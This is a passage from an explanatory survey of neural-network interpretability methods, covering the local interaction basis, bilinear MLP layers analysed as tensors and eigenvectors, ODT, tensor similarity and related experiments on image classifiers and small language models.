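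This explanation overlaps with superposition, since networks can store extra features with little interference only if each is rare, but the two are different. Suppose a layer has two features that are never active together, and their directions are 45 degrees apart. The layer has enough dimensions for both, yet LIB may fail to return either one, because it computes one set of directions from both kinds of input. Computing LIB on a narrow kind of text could help separate the two explanations. If the directions became readable, averaging over different kinds of input would be at least part of the problem, although a narrow dataset probably also contains fewer features.

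The measure of edge strength may have made the graphs look denser than they are. It is a root mean square over the dataset, so an edge with an attribution of 10 on one token in 10,000 has a strength of 0.1 and ranks below an edge with an attribution of 0.2 on every token. The procedure therefore removes the rare edge first, even if the model depends on it. This could also help explain the missing modules, but it can't explain why the directions were hard to read, because LIB chooses them before it computes any edges.

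A reader commenting on the announcement suggested that gradients might also miss important connections. When an attention head puts nearly all its attention on one token, small changes to its attention scores have almost no effect, so the derivatives are close to zero even though a large change could redirect the head. The reply was that gradients taken along a path from a baseline had given similar results, and that such a connection can carry at most one bit of information, though that bit may be important. In any case, MLPs have no attention scores, and their edges were dense too.

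Superposition and the single average basis are the most plausible of these explanations because they could account for both the dense graphs and the unreadable directions. We can't tell from the experiments which matters more.

In the paper, Bushnaq and colleagues said they were interested in extending LIB to allow more directions than dimensions. By January 2025, Apollo Research's criticism had become more general. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that methods which decompose a layer's activations in isolation are likely to find features of the activations, meaning directions that explain their statistics, instead of the features the model uses in its computations. Part of this criticism doesn't apply to LIB, because its Jacobians take into account what the next layer does. But LIB still describes each layer by a fixed set of directions in its activation space. Later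 that month, Bushnaq and others published the first form of parameter decomposition.

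## How a bilinear layer can be read as a tensor

The local interaction basis has to average over a dataset because a Jacobian describes a nonlinear layer only near one input. A year earlier, in May 2023, Sharkey had proposed changing the network instead. If an MLP multiplies two linear maps of its input together rather than applying the usual nonlinearity, one fixed array of numbers computed from the weights alone describes what it does on every input.

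### Why an ordinary MLP resists reading

No table of pairwise interactions can describe a ReLU neuron that computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃), where each input is 0 or 1. When x₂ and x₃ are both off, switching on x₁ raises the output by 1. It does the same when only x₂ is on, but nothing when only x₃ is on. If the influences of x₂ and x₃ on this effect added up, switching on x₁ would also do nothing when both are on. Instead, it raises the output from 0 to 1, so the effect of x₁ depends on x₂ and x₃ jointly.

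A neuron in a language model has hundreds or thousands of inputs, and *Weight-based Decomposition* points out that a nonlinearity typically creates interactions of all orders among them. The nonlinearity also acts on each neuron separately, so we can't rewrite the layer in terms of directions that mix neurons, as we could with a linear layer.

Sharkey describes the problem using a "modifier vector", m(x). Any layer of this kind computes m(x) ⊙ (Wx), where ⊙ is element-wise multiplication. For a ReLU layer, m(x) has a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off, so on any one input the layer is the matrix W with some rows set to zero. To explain the layer, we would have to explain which rows are set to zero. But the only general formula for m(x) divides the layer's output by Wx, which is circular because the output is what we wanted to explain.

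### A layer made of products

A bilinear layer computes

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx).

A bilinear layer's modifier vector is Wx, a linear function of the input. In a transformer, a third matrix P then maps the products back to the residual stream. Bilinear layers already existed as a variant of the gated MLPs in current language models, and they had performed at least as well as standard MLPs in models of about 120 million parameters.

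Output i of the layer is the product of two sums, and we can multiply it out:

(Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ)(Σₖ Vᵢₖxₖ) = Σⱼₖ Bᵢⱼₖ xⱼxₖ, where Bᵢⱼₖ = WᵢⱼVᵢₖ.

The numbers Bᵢⱼₖ form a three-dimensional array, or third-order tensor. Each entry is the weight on the product of inputs j and k in output i. The layer is therefore linear in the pairwise products of its inputs, though not in the inputs themselves.

This carries over from coordinates to features. Suppose the input is a sum of feature directions d₁, d₂ and so on, with strengths a₁, a₂ and so on. The output is then the sum, over all ordered pairs of features, of

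aᵢaⱼ · (Wdᵢ) ⊙ (Vdⱼ).

The feature directions don't have to be at right angles, and there can be more of them than the layer has dimensions, so the formula also holds for features in superposition. Each pair of features contributes the same amount regardless of which other features are present. Sharkey calls such a layer additively pairwise nonlinear, and calls the ReLU neuron above fully nonlinear.

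In a purely quadratic layer, doubling the input quadruples the output, and x and −x give the same output. Biases relax these constraints, because (Wx + b) ⊙ (Vx + c) expands into the quadratic term Wx ⊙ Vx, the linear term c ⊙ Wx + b ⊙ Vx, and the constant b ⊙ c. Adding an extra input that always equals 1 lets a single tensor represent all three terms. Bushnaq and colleagues later used the same device for LIB. Pearce and colleagues left biases out of most of their models because omitting them did not harm performance.

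### Extending the 2021 framework to MLPs

Sharkey used the tensor to extend Elhage and colleagues' framework to a transformer with one block that includes a bilinear MLP. Once the attention pattern is fixed, the MLP's input is a sum of parts: the current token's embedding, and for each head the embeddings of earlier tokens multiplied by that head's OV matrix. The MLP multiplies every part by every part, which gives four kinds of term:

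- the current token enters through both W and V
- a head's output enters through W and the current token through V
- the current token enters through W and a head's output through V
- head outputs enter through both, from the same head or from two different heads

With 12 heads there are 13 parts and so 13² = 169 terms. Each term is a tensor that depends only on the weights, scaled by the attention paid to the tokens involved. If we also multiply by the embedding and unembedding, each term becomes a table with one entry for every combination of two input tokens and one output token. The entry shows how much the two input tokens together raise or lower the output token's score. Each table is the counterpart of the token-pair tables that Elhage and colleagues read, but far larger. For a vocabulary of 50,000 it has 125 trillion entries, so in practice we can only look up parts of it.

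The formula doesn't explain the attention pattern, which still comes from a nonlinear function, and it leaves out layer normalisation. The algebra grows quickly with a second block, and Sharkey left the analysis of models with two or more blocks as "lengthy exercises for the reader".

### Studying how features are built

Sharkey also had a more speculative reason to want bilinear layers. Some researchers suspect that the number of features a layer can represent grows exponentially with its number of neurons, which would make them too numerous to list. Olah had argued that we can understand a program without listing its possible runs, and Sharkey hoped we could likewise understand how a layer builds its features without listing them.

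In this picture, V supplies a set of default output features and W supplies a set of modifiers. If we find 100 directions for each, their products give up to 10,000 different output vectors, but we might only need to understand the 200 directions and the rule for combining them. This assumes we can make sense of a linear map of almost any size. Sharkey argues that if we can't, interpretability fails even for large linear regressions, let alone neural networks.

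Linear maps have no preferred directions, so someone has to choose the defaults and modifiers. Sharkey considered singular vectors of the weights but preferred independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose activations are as statistically independent as possible. He proposed then studying the default features that each input feature modifies most, giving priority to pairs that occur together in real text. The tensor comes from the weights alone, but this plan for interpreting it also needs data. The note reports no experiments, and he said that whether the approach would work was an empirical question.

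### From the tensor to eigenvectors

*Weight-based Decomposition* turned the idea into a procedure in June 2024, and Pearce and colleagues built on it that October. Write wₕ and vₕ for row h of W and V. The steps are:

1. Choose an output direction u, for example the unembedding vector of a token. Compute c = Pᵀu, which gives the weight cₕ of each product in the output along u.
2. Form the interaction matrix Q = Σₕ cₕwₕvₕᵀ. The output along u is then xᵀQx, a weighted sum over pairs of inputs.
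3. Replace Q with its symmetric part, ½(Q + Qᵀ).
4. Find the eigenvectors qᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ of this symmetric matrix.
5. Write the output along u as Σᵢ λᵢ(qᵢ·x)².

Step 3 does not change the layer's output, because the entry in row j and column k and the entry in row k and column j both multiply xⱼxₖ, so only their sum matters. Averaging the two also removes an arbitrary choice, since swapping W and V transposes Q without changing what the layer computes. The symmetry helps in step 4 because a symmetric matrix always has real eigenvalues and a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to each other.

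In the final formula, each term depends only on the input's component along its own eigenvector qᵢ. A positive eigenvalue can only raise the output along u, and a negative one can only lower it. Because the component is squared, its sign doesn't matter, so one eigenvector can respond to two opposite patterns. As with the SVD, keeping the terms whose eigenvalues are largest in magnitude gives the best approximation to the matrix for a given rank.

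### The smallest case

Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, W reads x₁, and V reads x₂. The output is x₁x₂. With w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), the interaction matrix has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and its symmetric part has rows (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0). The eigenvalues are 0.5 along (1, 1)/√2 and −0.5 along (1, −1)/√2, so

x₁x₂ = 0.5 · ((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − 0.5 · ((x₁ − x₂)/√2)².

The table shows the two terms for a few inputs.

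| Input | Positive term | Negative term | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 6.25 | −0.25 | 6 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| (0, 3) | 2.25 | −2.25 | 0 |
| (−2, −3) | 6.25 | −0.25 | 6 |

The terms cancel when only one input is present, but the positive term is larger when both are. As long as the inputs are never negative, the layer therefore behaves like a logical AND, which appears in the decomposition as one positive and one negative eigenvalue. Pearce and colleagues found such a pair, with eigenvalues of 0.62 and −0.66, in a small language model's circuit for negated sentiment.

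In general, the two eigenvalues of a product (w·x)(v·x) are ½(w·v + ‖w‖‖v‖) and ½(w·v − ‖w‖‖v‖), where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The first is never negative and the second is never positive. Conversely, the sum of any positive term and any negative term is a difference of two squares, a² − b², which factors into (a + b)(a − b), a product of two linear functions of the input.

We therefore can't safely interpret eigenvectors one at a time. In the example, neither eigenvector lies along x₁ or x₂, so someone who looked at each separately would report one detector for the sum of the inputs and another for their difference, and might miss the multiplication. We also can't tell from the eigenvalues which description is better, because a layer that used the sum as evidence for something and the difference as evidence against it would have the same matrix. To choose between the descriptions, we have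 to know which patterns occur in the inputs.

The example also shows why Pearce and colleagues use eigenvalues instead of singular values. The singular values of the symmetric matrix are both 0.5, so the SVD doesn't determine the directions. The eigenvalues are 0.5 and −0.5, and because they differ, the eigenvectors are well defined.

### What the analysis starts from

Step 1 assumes we have an output direction worth analyzing. Pearce and colleagues describe three ways to proceed, depending on what we already know.

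If we know features on both sides of the layer, we can rewrite the tensor in terms of them. The new entry for output feature a and input features b and c measures how strongly b and c together drive a. In Pearce and colleagues' small language model, the residual stream has 512 dimensions, so a sparse autoencoder with four times as many features has 2,048. Each output feature then has about 2.1 million possible pairs of input features, counting each feature paired with itself. But the autoencoder allows only 30 features to be active at once, so at most 465 of those pairs contribute for any one token. This approach uses data more heavily than the other two. It also describes the layer's response only to the autoencoder's reconstruction of the input, and the reconstruction always has some error.

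If we know only the output directions, the eigendecomposition finds the input directions that matter for each. These output directions might come from the unembedding, an autoencoder, or the analysis of a later layer. In an image classifier with a single bilinear layer, each class has its own unembedding direction, so the analysis needs only weights. In a deep model, the middle layers don't write directly to the final scores, so Pearce and colleagues rely on autoencoders for output directions.

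The eigenvectors for one output direction are at right angles to each other, but those for different output directions need not be. A layer with 512 dimensions and ten output classes can have up to 5,120 eigenvectors, so this method can return more directions than the layer has dimensions, which neither an SVD nor LIB can do.

When neither the input nor the output features are known, Pearce and colleagues use a form of higher-order SVD, which Sharkey had also suggested. They flatten the tensor's two input axes into one, so that a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs becomes a matrix with 512 rows and 262,144 columns, and take an ordinary SVD. Each term consists of an output direction and an interaction matrix, which they then decompose into eigenvectors. This version uses only the weights, so, like the 2022 method, it can't be used to determine which directions real inputs use.

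### Where the exactness ends

The tensor and the full set of eigenvectors reproduce the bilinear layer exactly on every input. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that a ReLU layer has no such description. The guarantee covers only the layer itself, not the attention or normalisation that produced its input, or what later layers do with its output. It also no longer holds if we keep only the top few eigenvectors. As with the SVD, an exact sum doesn't show that the individual terms are the right units.

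Most current language models keep a nonlinear gate in their MLPs. Pearce and colleagues converted a model with 1.1 billion parameters to bilinear MLPs by gradually removing its gate during fine-tuning, with a small increase in loss. The survey's conclusion that obtaining a bilinear MLP requires training from scratch is therefore slightly too strong.

### Stacking bilinear layers

Two bilinear layers in a row compute products of products, so the output is a polynomial of degree four. With L layers the degree is 2ᴸ. We can describe the whole network as a single tensor, but for three layers of width 256 that tensor has 256⁸, or about 2 × 10¹⁹, entries for each output. The number of weights grows only linearly with the number of layers. A tensor this large is useful only if we can analyse it without writing it out.

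*Weight-based Decomposition* made a first attempt at decomposing several layers together, working backwards from the output. Each eigenvector of the last layer is used as an output direction for the layer before it, which gives a new set of eigenvectors for that direction. Repeating this through the earlier layers produces a tree that describes the network exactly. But a two-layer network of width 300 has up to 300² = 90,000 eigenvectors at the bottom of the tree for each class, and each further layer multiplies that number by 300. The paper proposes the tree as a tool for toy models and describes it as unlikely to scale.

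Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, avoid the tree by finding one set of directions for each connection between layers, ranked by their importance to the whole network. Their algorithm, ODT, has three steps:

1. Orthogonalise. Starting at the input, rewrite each layer so that its outputs have equal strength and are at right angles to one another, as tensors. Move the leftover matrix into the next layer, which takes two copies of it. At the end, the final unembedding holds all the differences in strength.
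2. Diagonalise. Starting at the output, compute a square matrix for each connection that measures how much each hidden direction contributes to the network's overall tensor. The eigenvectors of this matrix are the new directions. The matrix for one connection follows from the matrix for the connection above it, so the algorithm never has to build the full tensor.
3. Truncate. Drop the directions with small eigenvalues.

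The first two steps resemble LIB's whitening and rotation, except that ODT uses only the weights. For a network of width h, running time grows as h⁴ and memory as h³, but time and the number of weights grow linearly with depth. Memory is the main constraint for wide networks, since at a width of 4,096 the array for one layer would have 69 billion entries. Dooms and colleagues also prove a bound on the error in the overall tensor after truncation, but not on the error in the network's predictions.

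They tested ODT on a three-layer network that reads house numbers in street photographs with about 85% accuracy. About 70% of the hidden dimensions could be removed with no loss of accuracy. An SVD of each layer separately suggested that between 83 and 229 dimensions matter per layer, while ODT put the figure between 2 and 13. So analysing layers one at a time can miss a simple structure that appears only when the layers are composed.

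But the structure was simple partly because the network made little use of its depth. In the first two layers, about 90% of the weight (by norm) was in interactions with the constant input, which are linear. A network with a single bilinear layer reached 83.8% on the same task, so the other two layers added less than two percentage points. The experiment shows that ODT can detect unused depth, but not that it can find simple structure in a network whose later layers use the products computed by earlier ones. Dooms and colleagues expect such networks to be harder to interpret. ReLU networks were about two points more accurate at most of the depths tested.

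*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar recursion to compare two whole networks. Its measure, tensor similarity, is the cosine similarity between the networks' overall tensors. The recursion starts at the input and computes a matrix of inner products between the hidden units of one network and those of the other. At each bilinear layer, it updates this matrix with a few matrix multiplications and two element-by-element products. The amount of computation again grows linearly with depth, and the method needs no data.

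A measure based on weights can detect changes that ordinary inputs don't reveal. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a one-layer digit classifier to answer "9" whenever an image contained a small black diamond. On clean images, the network's outputs were almost the same before and after this training. Tensor similarity showed the change more clearly, especially in the part of the tensor for the digit 9.

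For deep networks, the recursion gives up part of the guarantee. A single layer's tensor has a unique symmetric form, so two layers that compute the same function have the same symmetric tensor. Making the tensor of a deep network fully symmetric would mean writing it out, so Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues make each layer symmetric separately. That isn't quite enough. Suppose one network computes x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ and multiplies the results, while another computes x₁x₃ and x₂x₄ and multiplies those. Both output x₁x₂x₃x₄ on every input, yet the recursion gives them a similarity of zero. A similarity of one therefore shows that two deep networks compute the same function up to scale, but a low similarity doesn't show that they compute different ones. (One could reply that these two networks do use different mechanisms, but the stated aim was to compare functions.)

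Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues include attention by replacing its usual nonlinearity with a product of two linear attention patterns, which makes each attention layer a polynomial of degree five. They also replace layer normalisation with division by a single number, applied once before the unembedding. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* (2026), Riggs reports that 500-million-parameter language models with changes of this kind needed about 4% more training data than ordinary models to reach the same loss. Allowing for caveats, he estimates that they could be anywhere from 15% worse to 10% better than ordinary models.

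The drawbacks of the architecture may therefore be modest, but neither Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues nor Dooms and colleagues applied their method to a deep transformer with both attention and MLPs. The largest model in the first study was a two-layer language model with attention and no MLPs, and the largest in the second was a three-layer image classifier with MLPs and no attention.

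## Bilinear networks trained on images and text

Pearce and colleagues got their clearest results from image classifiers with a single bilinear layer, though they also studied bilinear MLPs inside transformers with attention. Analyzing the image classifiers requires no data, and anyone can judge an eigenvector by viewing it as an image. Analyzing the language models mostly depends on sparse autoencoders as well, which makes it harder to tell how much of the structure comes from the weights.

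### Eigenvectors that look like strokes

The classifiers classify images from MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, or Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. For each class, Pearce and colleagues computed the eigenvectors of the interaction matrix and used the embedding weights to turn each one into an image with positive and negative regions. Because of the squaring, an input that matches only one region gets a large response, whether that region is positive or negative. An input that matches both gets a small response because the positive and negative contributions cancel.

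For the digit 5, the two strongest positive eigenvectors match the top horizontal stroke at slightly different positions, and the next two match the bottom of the digit. The negative eigenvectors are less clear, but mostly match things a 5 doesn't have, such as an upward curve in the top right. The strongest negative eigenvector for 4 matches a stroke that would turn a 4 into a 9. On Fashion-MNIST, the eigenvectors mostly mark edges, such as the gap between trouser legs.

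Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit are far from zero. *Weight-based Decomposition*, an earlier, smaller study that Pearce and two co-authors presented at an ICML workshop in 2024, found that keeping only ten eigenvectors per digit in a network of width 300 lowered accuracy by less than 1%. A person could therefore see nearly everything that matters for the network's accuracy by looking at about a hundred pictures, one per eigenvector.

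The pictures still have to be interpreted together. In one network from the workshop paper, the three images that most strongly activated the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. The strongest negative eigenvector for 1 responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, which a 4 has and a 1 lacks, so it presumably cancels the mistake. Pearce and colleagues give a similar example with a badly drawn 5. The positive eigenvectors for 5, 6 and 8 responded to it about equally, and the network classified it correctly because the negative eigenvectors suppressed 5 the least.

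In a two-layer network, each digit typically had one large positive and one large negative eigenvalue in the second layer. When the researchers traced these back through the first layer for the digit 6, they found sharp lines specific to a 6 that raised its score, and vague 6-like shapes that lowered it. *Weight-based Decomposition* suggests that the vague shapes lower the score for digits that merely resemble a 6, while a real 6 matches the sharp lines well enough to outweigh this effect. This is plausible, but the paper presents it as a hypothesis and reports no test.

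### Do the same eigenvectors come back?

The discussion of GPT-2's singular vectors left open whether the directions would stay similar after small changes to the weights. Pearce and colleagues ran a stricter test on MNIST by retraining networks from different random starting points. The top eigenvectors of two networks of the same size had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, and the similarity was higher for larger networks. In the workshop paper, the best matches between networks of width 300 had similarities of about 0.9 for roughly the top five eigenvectors per digit. Similarities with networks a tenth as wide were 0.5 to 0.6, although the eigenvectors could still look alike as images.

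So the top eigenvectors are well defined and consistent across training runs, but this doesn't show that they are the network's units of computation. All the networks were trained on the same digits, so a method that returned the average picture of a 3 would also give consistent results.

MNIST may also suit bilinear layers unusually well. Belrose and Rigg (2025) point out in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* that people struggle to tell real MNIST digits from samples of a Gaussian mixture fitted to them, which models the images of each digit as one bell-shaped cloud with its own mean and covariance matrix. If the classes really were Gaussian, the best possible classifier would compare quadratic functions of the pixels, one per class, and a bilinear layer computes functions of this kind. A few readable eigenvectors per class are therefore less surprising on MNIST than they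 would be on photographs.

### Noise and weight decay

How readable the eigenvectors are depends on how the network was trained. Without regularisation, they have large values on scattered pixels near the edge of the image, where digits rarely reach. Adding random noise to every training image removes these large values and makes the eigenvectors look like digits. In the workshop experiments, noise at every layer also raised accuracy slightly, from 98.05% to 98.34%. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, made the eigenvectors smoother but reduced accuracy somewhat. A network trained with both noise and weight decay was as accurate as one trained without them, and much easier to read.

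Pearce and colleagues contradict themselves about what noise does to the number of important eigenvectors. Their main text says that more noise gives a lower-rank spectrum. In an appendix they measure this with

(Σ|λᵢ|)² / Σλᵢ²,

which equals k when k eigenvalues have the same size and the rest are zero. By this measure, noise increases the number of important eigenvectors and weight decay reduces it. The measurement is more reliable than the impression in the main text. It also means that the two treatments help in different ways: noise cleans up each picture, and weight decay leaves fewer pictures to look at.

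They also tried dropout, which switches off random units during training, but it had little effect even at high rates. Shifting the training images by several pixels produced several copies of the same eigenvector in different places, which raised the rank. Noise that flips single pixels to black or white gave lower accuracy and less readable eigenvectors than Gaussian noise, and smooth patches of noise did worst.

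Equally accurate networks can therefore differ greatly in how readable their weights are. Only the person who trains a network can choose the readable version, so this doesn't help someone who receives a finished one. However, the scattered edge pixels may accurately describe what the unregularised network learned, in which case the method succeeded even though the eigenvectors are ugly.

### Changing the input

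Pearce and colleagues used the eigenvectors to predict which changes to an image would make the network misclassify it. They computed fixed patterns from one digit's eigenvectors, without running the network, and added them to the test images. These patterns reduced accuracy more than the same patterns with their pixels shuffled, and a larger share of the misclassified images were labeled as that digit. In the network trained without noise, changing only the outer pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of images was enough to cause errors.

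This is good evidence that the unregularised network depends on those pixels, and that the eigenvectors correctly describe a weakness that ordinary test images would hardly reveal. It is weaker evidence for the individual eigenvectors. Shuffled pixels are a poor control for that because they fall outside the space that the eigenvectors span, the same problem that random matrices had as a control in 2022. Random mixtures of the top eigenvectors would have been a fairer comparison.

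Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used weights to locate a change in a network without interpreting any eigenvectors. They trained a one-layer classifier on house numbers containing the digits 0 to 4, added the other digits one at a time, then removed the 9s and later restored them. After the 9s were removed, the part of the tensor for the digit 9 closely resembled those from before the network had seen any 9s, and was nearly orthogonal to those from the stages with 9s.

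In a second experiment, they trained a single bilinear layer on modular addition, the task that Bushnaq and colleagues had used for LIB. Test accuracy jumped from chance to perfect, but the tensor kept changing afterwards in ways that accuracy could not show. The frequencies that the network used settled only near the end of training.

### A classifier with a known rule

Nobody knows in advance what the right eigenvectors are for digits, so Pearce and colleagues borrowed a task from a public interpretability challenge in which contestants had to discover the hidden rule behind a classifier's labels. The rule was to answer "true" if an image resembled a particular picture of a 1, or that picture with black and white swapped, and "false" otherwise. Earlier researchers had solved the challenge using a combination of methods, along with the original dataset and a hint.

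The eigenvector method doesn't work on the challenge's own network, so Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear one on the same rule. They analysed the direction that separates "true" from "false" and found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector was the hidden picture. The other eigenvalues were close to zero. Two much weaker eigenvectors seemed to fit peculiarities of the training images, and they disappeared with stronger regularisation. This was the one task where biases helped a lot, because the network needed a similarity threshold. Without biases, it learned other quadratic patterns that generalised poorly.

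The result is impressive, since the rule can be read off a single picture, but the rule also suits the method very well. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and we subtract 0.5 from each, swapping black and white reverses the sign of the image. The overlap with the hidden picture then changes sign but its square stays the same, so one squared overlap plus a threshold covers both halves of the rule. A rule such as "the image contains two separate loops" would have been a much harder test. Pearce and colleagues also knew the answer before they looked, unlike the people who solved the original challenge.

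### Reading ordinary MLPs as quadratics

Belrose and Rigg tried to get the same kind of eigenvectors without changing the architecture. They fitted the best quadratic approximation to an MNIST classifier with one hidden layer of ReLUs. For Gaussian inputs, they derived exact formulas for the best fit, which need only the network's weights and the mean and covariance of the data. When they modelled MNIST as a mixture with one Gaussian per digit, the formulas for the quadratic fit took too much computation, so they started from the fit for a simpler Gaussian and finished it by gradient descent.

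The quadratic explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. Its top eigenvector for the digit 3 gradually came to look like a 3 during training. It was clearest after about 4,000 to 16,000 updates, then developed artefacts as the network overfitted.

They also tested the ten singular directions of a linear approximation to the ReLU network. Removing four of them from the test images brought the network's accuracy below 50%, and removing all ten brought it close to chance, though people could still read the digits. So the network itself depends on directions computed from its approximation.

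If this quadratic approximation worked more widely, nobody would need to train bilinear networks just to interpret them. But it lacks the exactness that was the main argument for bilinear layers, and the 95% figure applies to images drawn from the fitted mixture. That hardly matters on MNIST. In a language model, a Gaussian may describe the inputs to a middle layer poorly, and the quadratic could miss what the layer does on rare inputs.

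*Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, a 2026 paper, covers editing networks as well as reading them. It argues that changing the weights of an ordinary MLP to suppress one behaviour risks damaging others, and it proposes using the orthogonal eigenvectors of a bilinear layer to separate behaviours. The separation holds within one output direction, but Pearce and colleagues noticed that eigenvectors for different digits overlap considerably, so changing one digit's eigenvectors could still affect another digit.

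### Words in a one-layer model

*Weight-based Decomposition* includes a first attempt at analysing a language model, a one-layer transformer trained on TinyStories. The model has 22 million parameters and a vocabulary of only 4,096 tokens. The researchers left out biases and normalisation to keep the algebra exact. Even with this small vocabulary, a table of every combination of earlier, current and next token has about 69 billion entries per attention head, so they looked only at the largest entries.

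In one head, 99 of the 100 largest entries predicted an opening quotation mark after a verb of speaking, such as "say" or "shout", followed by a comma or colon. Another head contributed most when a quotation mark had appeared earlier in the text and the current token was punctuation, a pattern that predicts the closing mark. Elhage and colleagues read such token patterns from attention-only models, but here the patterns also include the MLP's contribution.

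The researchers also computed eigenvectors for the output "swim". At first, several of these responded to grammar that suits any verb, such as "love to", so the researchers subtracted the average unembedding of nine other verbs. One positive eigenvector then responded to aquatic animals, and a negative one to water that people don't usually swim in, such as rain, puddles and baths. Surprisingly, the strongest negative eigenvector responded to words connected with swimming. The researchers suspect that it cancels a crude prediction already in the residual stream so that the MLP can make a better one. The strongest positive eigenvector responded both to "love to" and to putting on clothes, the latter because "swim" can also begin "swimsuit".

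These eigenvectors come from the weights alone, but the researchers worked out their meanings from the passages that activated each one most strongly, since an eigenvector in a language model can't be viewed as a picture. They also had to change the output direction before the results made sense, which is reasonable but leaves some room for choosing the version that is easiest to interpret.

### The "not good" circuit

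In the full paper, Pearce and colleagues studied a six-layer TinyStories model with 33 million parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the inputs and outputs of its MLPs, then analyzed how the output features depend on the input features.

Their main example concerns two output features in the fourth layer. Both are active on words such as "not" and "never". One raises the scores of positive words such as "good" and "safe", and the other raises the scores of negative words such as "bad" and "sad". The two features point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.975.

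Pearce and colleagues call the first one the not-good feature. Its strongest interactions are between two groups of input features, one for negation and one that favours negative words. Neither group has much effect without the other. So if the story so far makes "bad" likely and the current word is "not", the layer promotes "good" instead.

Two of the interaction matrix's eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, are far outside the range for a random matrix whose entries have the same spread. Together, their eigenvectors form the logical AND from the earlier two-input example, where the inputs are now negation and a leaning towards negative words.

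The researchers predicted the feature's activation from these two eigenvectors alone with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 when counting only tokens where the feature is active. The squares of these correlations, 0.44 and 0.58, are the shares of the variance that the best straight-line prediction would explain. The two eigenvectors therefore capture the main idea but miss about half the variation, which must come from the hundreds of weaker eigenvectors.

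The researchers say they cherry-picked this circuit. It shows that a bilinear layer can contain a nonlinear mechanism that a person can understand from the layer's weights, once someone has supplied the features, but not how common such mechanisms are. They don't report removing the two eigenvectors from the model to check whether its sentences change, which would have been the natural counterpart to the experiments on digits.

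### Two eigenvectors for most features

To see whether the circuit was typical, Pearce and colleagues measured the same correlation for all the output features in one layer of each of three models. These were the TinyStories model and two models trained on web text, with 162 million and 335 million parameters. The correlation averaged about 0.65 with one eigenvector and rose steadily with more. With two eigenvectors, most features had a correlation above 0.75.

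They counted only tokens on which the feature was active, because the smaller values on other tokens are mostly noise. This is reasonable for studying what determines how strongly a feature responds. But a description of a mechanism should also cover when the feature stays off, and the measure doesn't penalise two eigenvectors that respond strongly on tokens where the feature is inactive. For the not-good feature, where both figures are available, including all tokens lowered the correlation from 0.76 to 0.66.

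The project's summary page, *Bilinear Decomposition*, suggests that eigenvectors could partly resolve feature splitting, in which an autoencoder divides one feature into several narrower ones. If several dictionary features share the same top eigenvectors, the layer may treat them as one feature, and this information from the weights would be useful for correcting the dictionary.

### Is the structure in the weights or in the dictionary?

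In an appendix, Pearce and colleagues describe training five autoencoders on the same MLP in the largest model, each for twice as long as the one before. They then measured how well two eigenvectors predict each feature.

| Relative training time | Reconstruction error | Loss recovered | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
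| 8 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

"Loss recovered" is the share of the MLP's contribution to the model's predictions that remains when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the real output. The five autoencoders are nearly the same by the usual standards, but the correlation more than triples across them. With short training, two eigenvectors predicted one group of features well and the other hardly at all. With longer training, the features moved towards the well-predicted group.

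The language model's weights are the same in every row, so they alone cannot explain the increase. An interaction matrix depends on both the weights and the output direction, and along most directions it may have no simple structure. The finding that "features are surprisingly low-rank" is therefore about the particular directions the autoencoder found, and another dictionary that looks just as good could give a very different result.

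The structure may still come from the layer rather than the autoencoder. The autoencoder was trained only on activations, and nothing in its training rewarded directions with few large eigenvalues. If longer training moves it towards such directions anyway, the simplest explanation is that the layer computes certain outputs in a simple way and a poorly trained dictionary mixes these outputs together. The number of important eigenvectors would then be a useful test of a dictionary, and a more sensitive one than reconstruction error.

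Two eigenvectors might also predict those features well simply because each feature is mostly one hidden unit. Each hidden unit of a bilinear layer computes a single product, which has one positive and one negative eigenvalue. The MLP's output is a sum of fixed vectors, one per hidden unit, each multiplied by that unit's product. An autoencoder is trained to write the output as this kind of sum, so with enough training it might recover the output vectors of individual hidden units.

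The eigenvalues of the negation circuit are consistent with this account, since a single unit whose two weight vectors are nearly at right angles would give a pair like 0.62 and −0.66. But any positive and negative pair can be written as one product, so this doesn't show that the account is right. A test would compare how well one hidden unit and two eigenvectors predict each feature, but Pearce and colleagues don't report this comparison. If one unit predicted each feature as well, much of the structure would be in the weights, but researchers could find it by looking at single units, without an eigendecomposition.

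The choice of dictionary also affects how good the results look overall. The five autoencoders in the table have sixteen features for every dimension of the layer, and the best of them reaches an average of 0.59 with two eigenvectors. The main experiment used dictionaries with four features per dimension and reached about 0.65 with one eigenvector. Even the best autoencoder in the table fails to recover a third of the MLP's contribution, so an analysis of its features does not cover that part.

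Belrose and Rigg raise the same worry about autoencoders in general, noting that nobody knows how much their features reflect the model and how much they reflect the data. Searching the tensor directly for output directions with simple interaction matrices could avoid this problem. Pearce and colleagues suggest a similar approach, learning a sparse dictionary from the weights instead of the activations, but leave it to future work.

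*Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) later used bilinear layers to analyse a model's activations instead of its weights. It puts the layers inside an autoencoder, so that each feature is a product of two linear functions of an activation. The paper does not rely on a few strong directions because a model's activations typically span all the available dimensions, and methods based on low rank can therefore miss much of their structure.

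### What a bilinear layer costs

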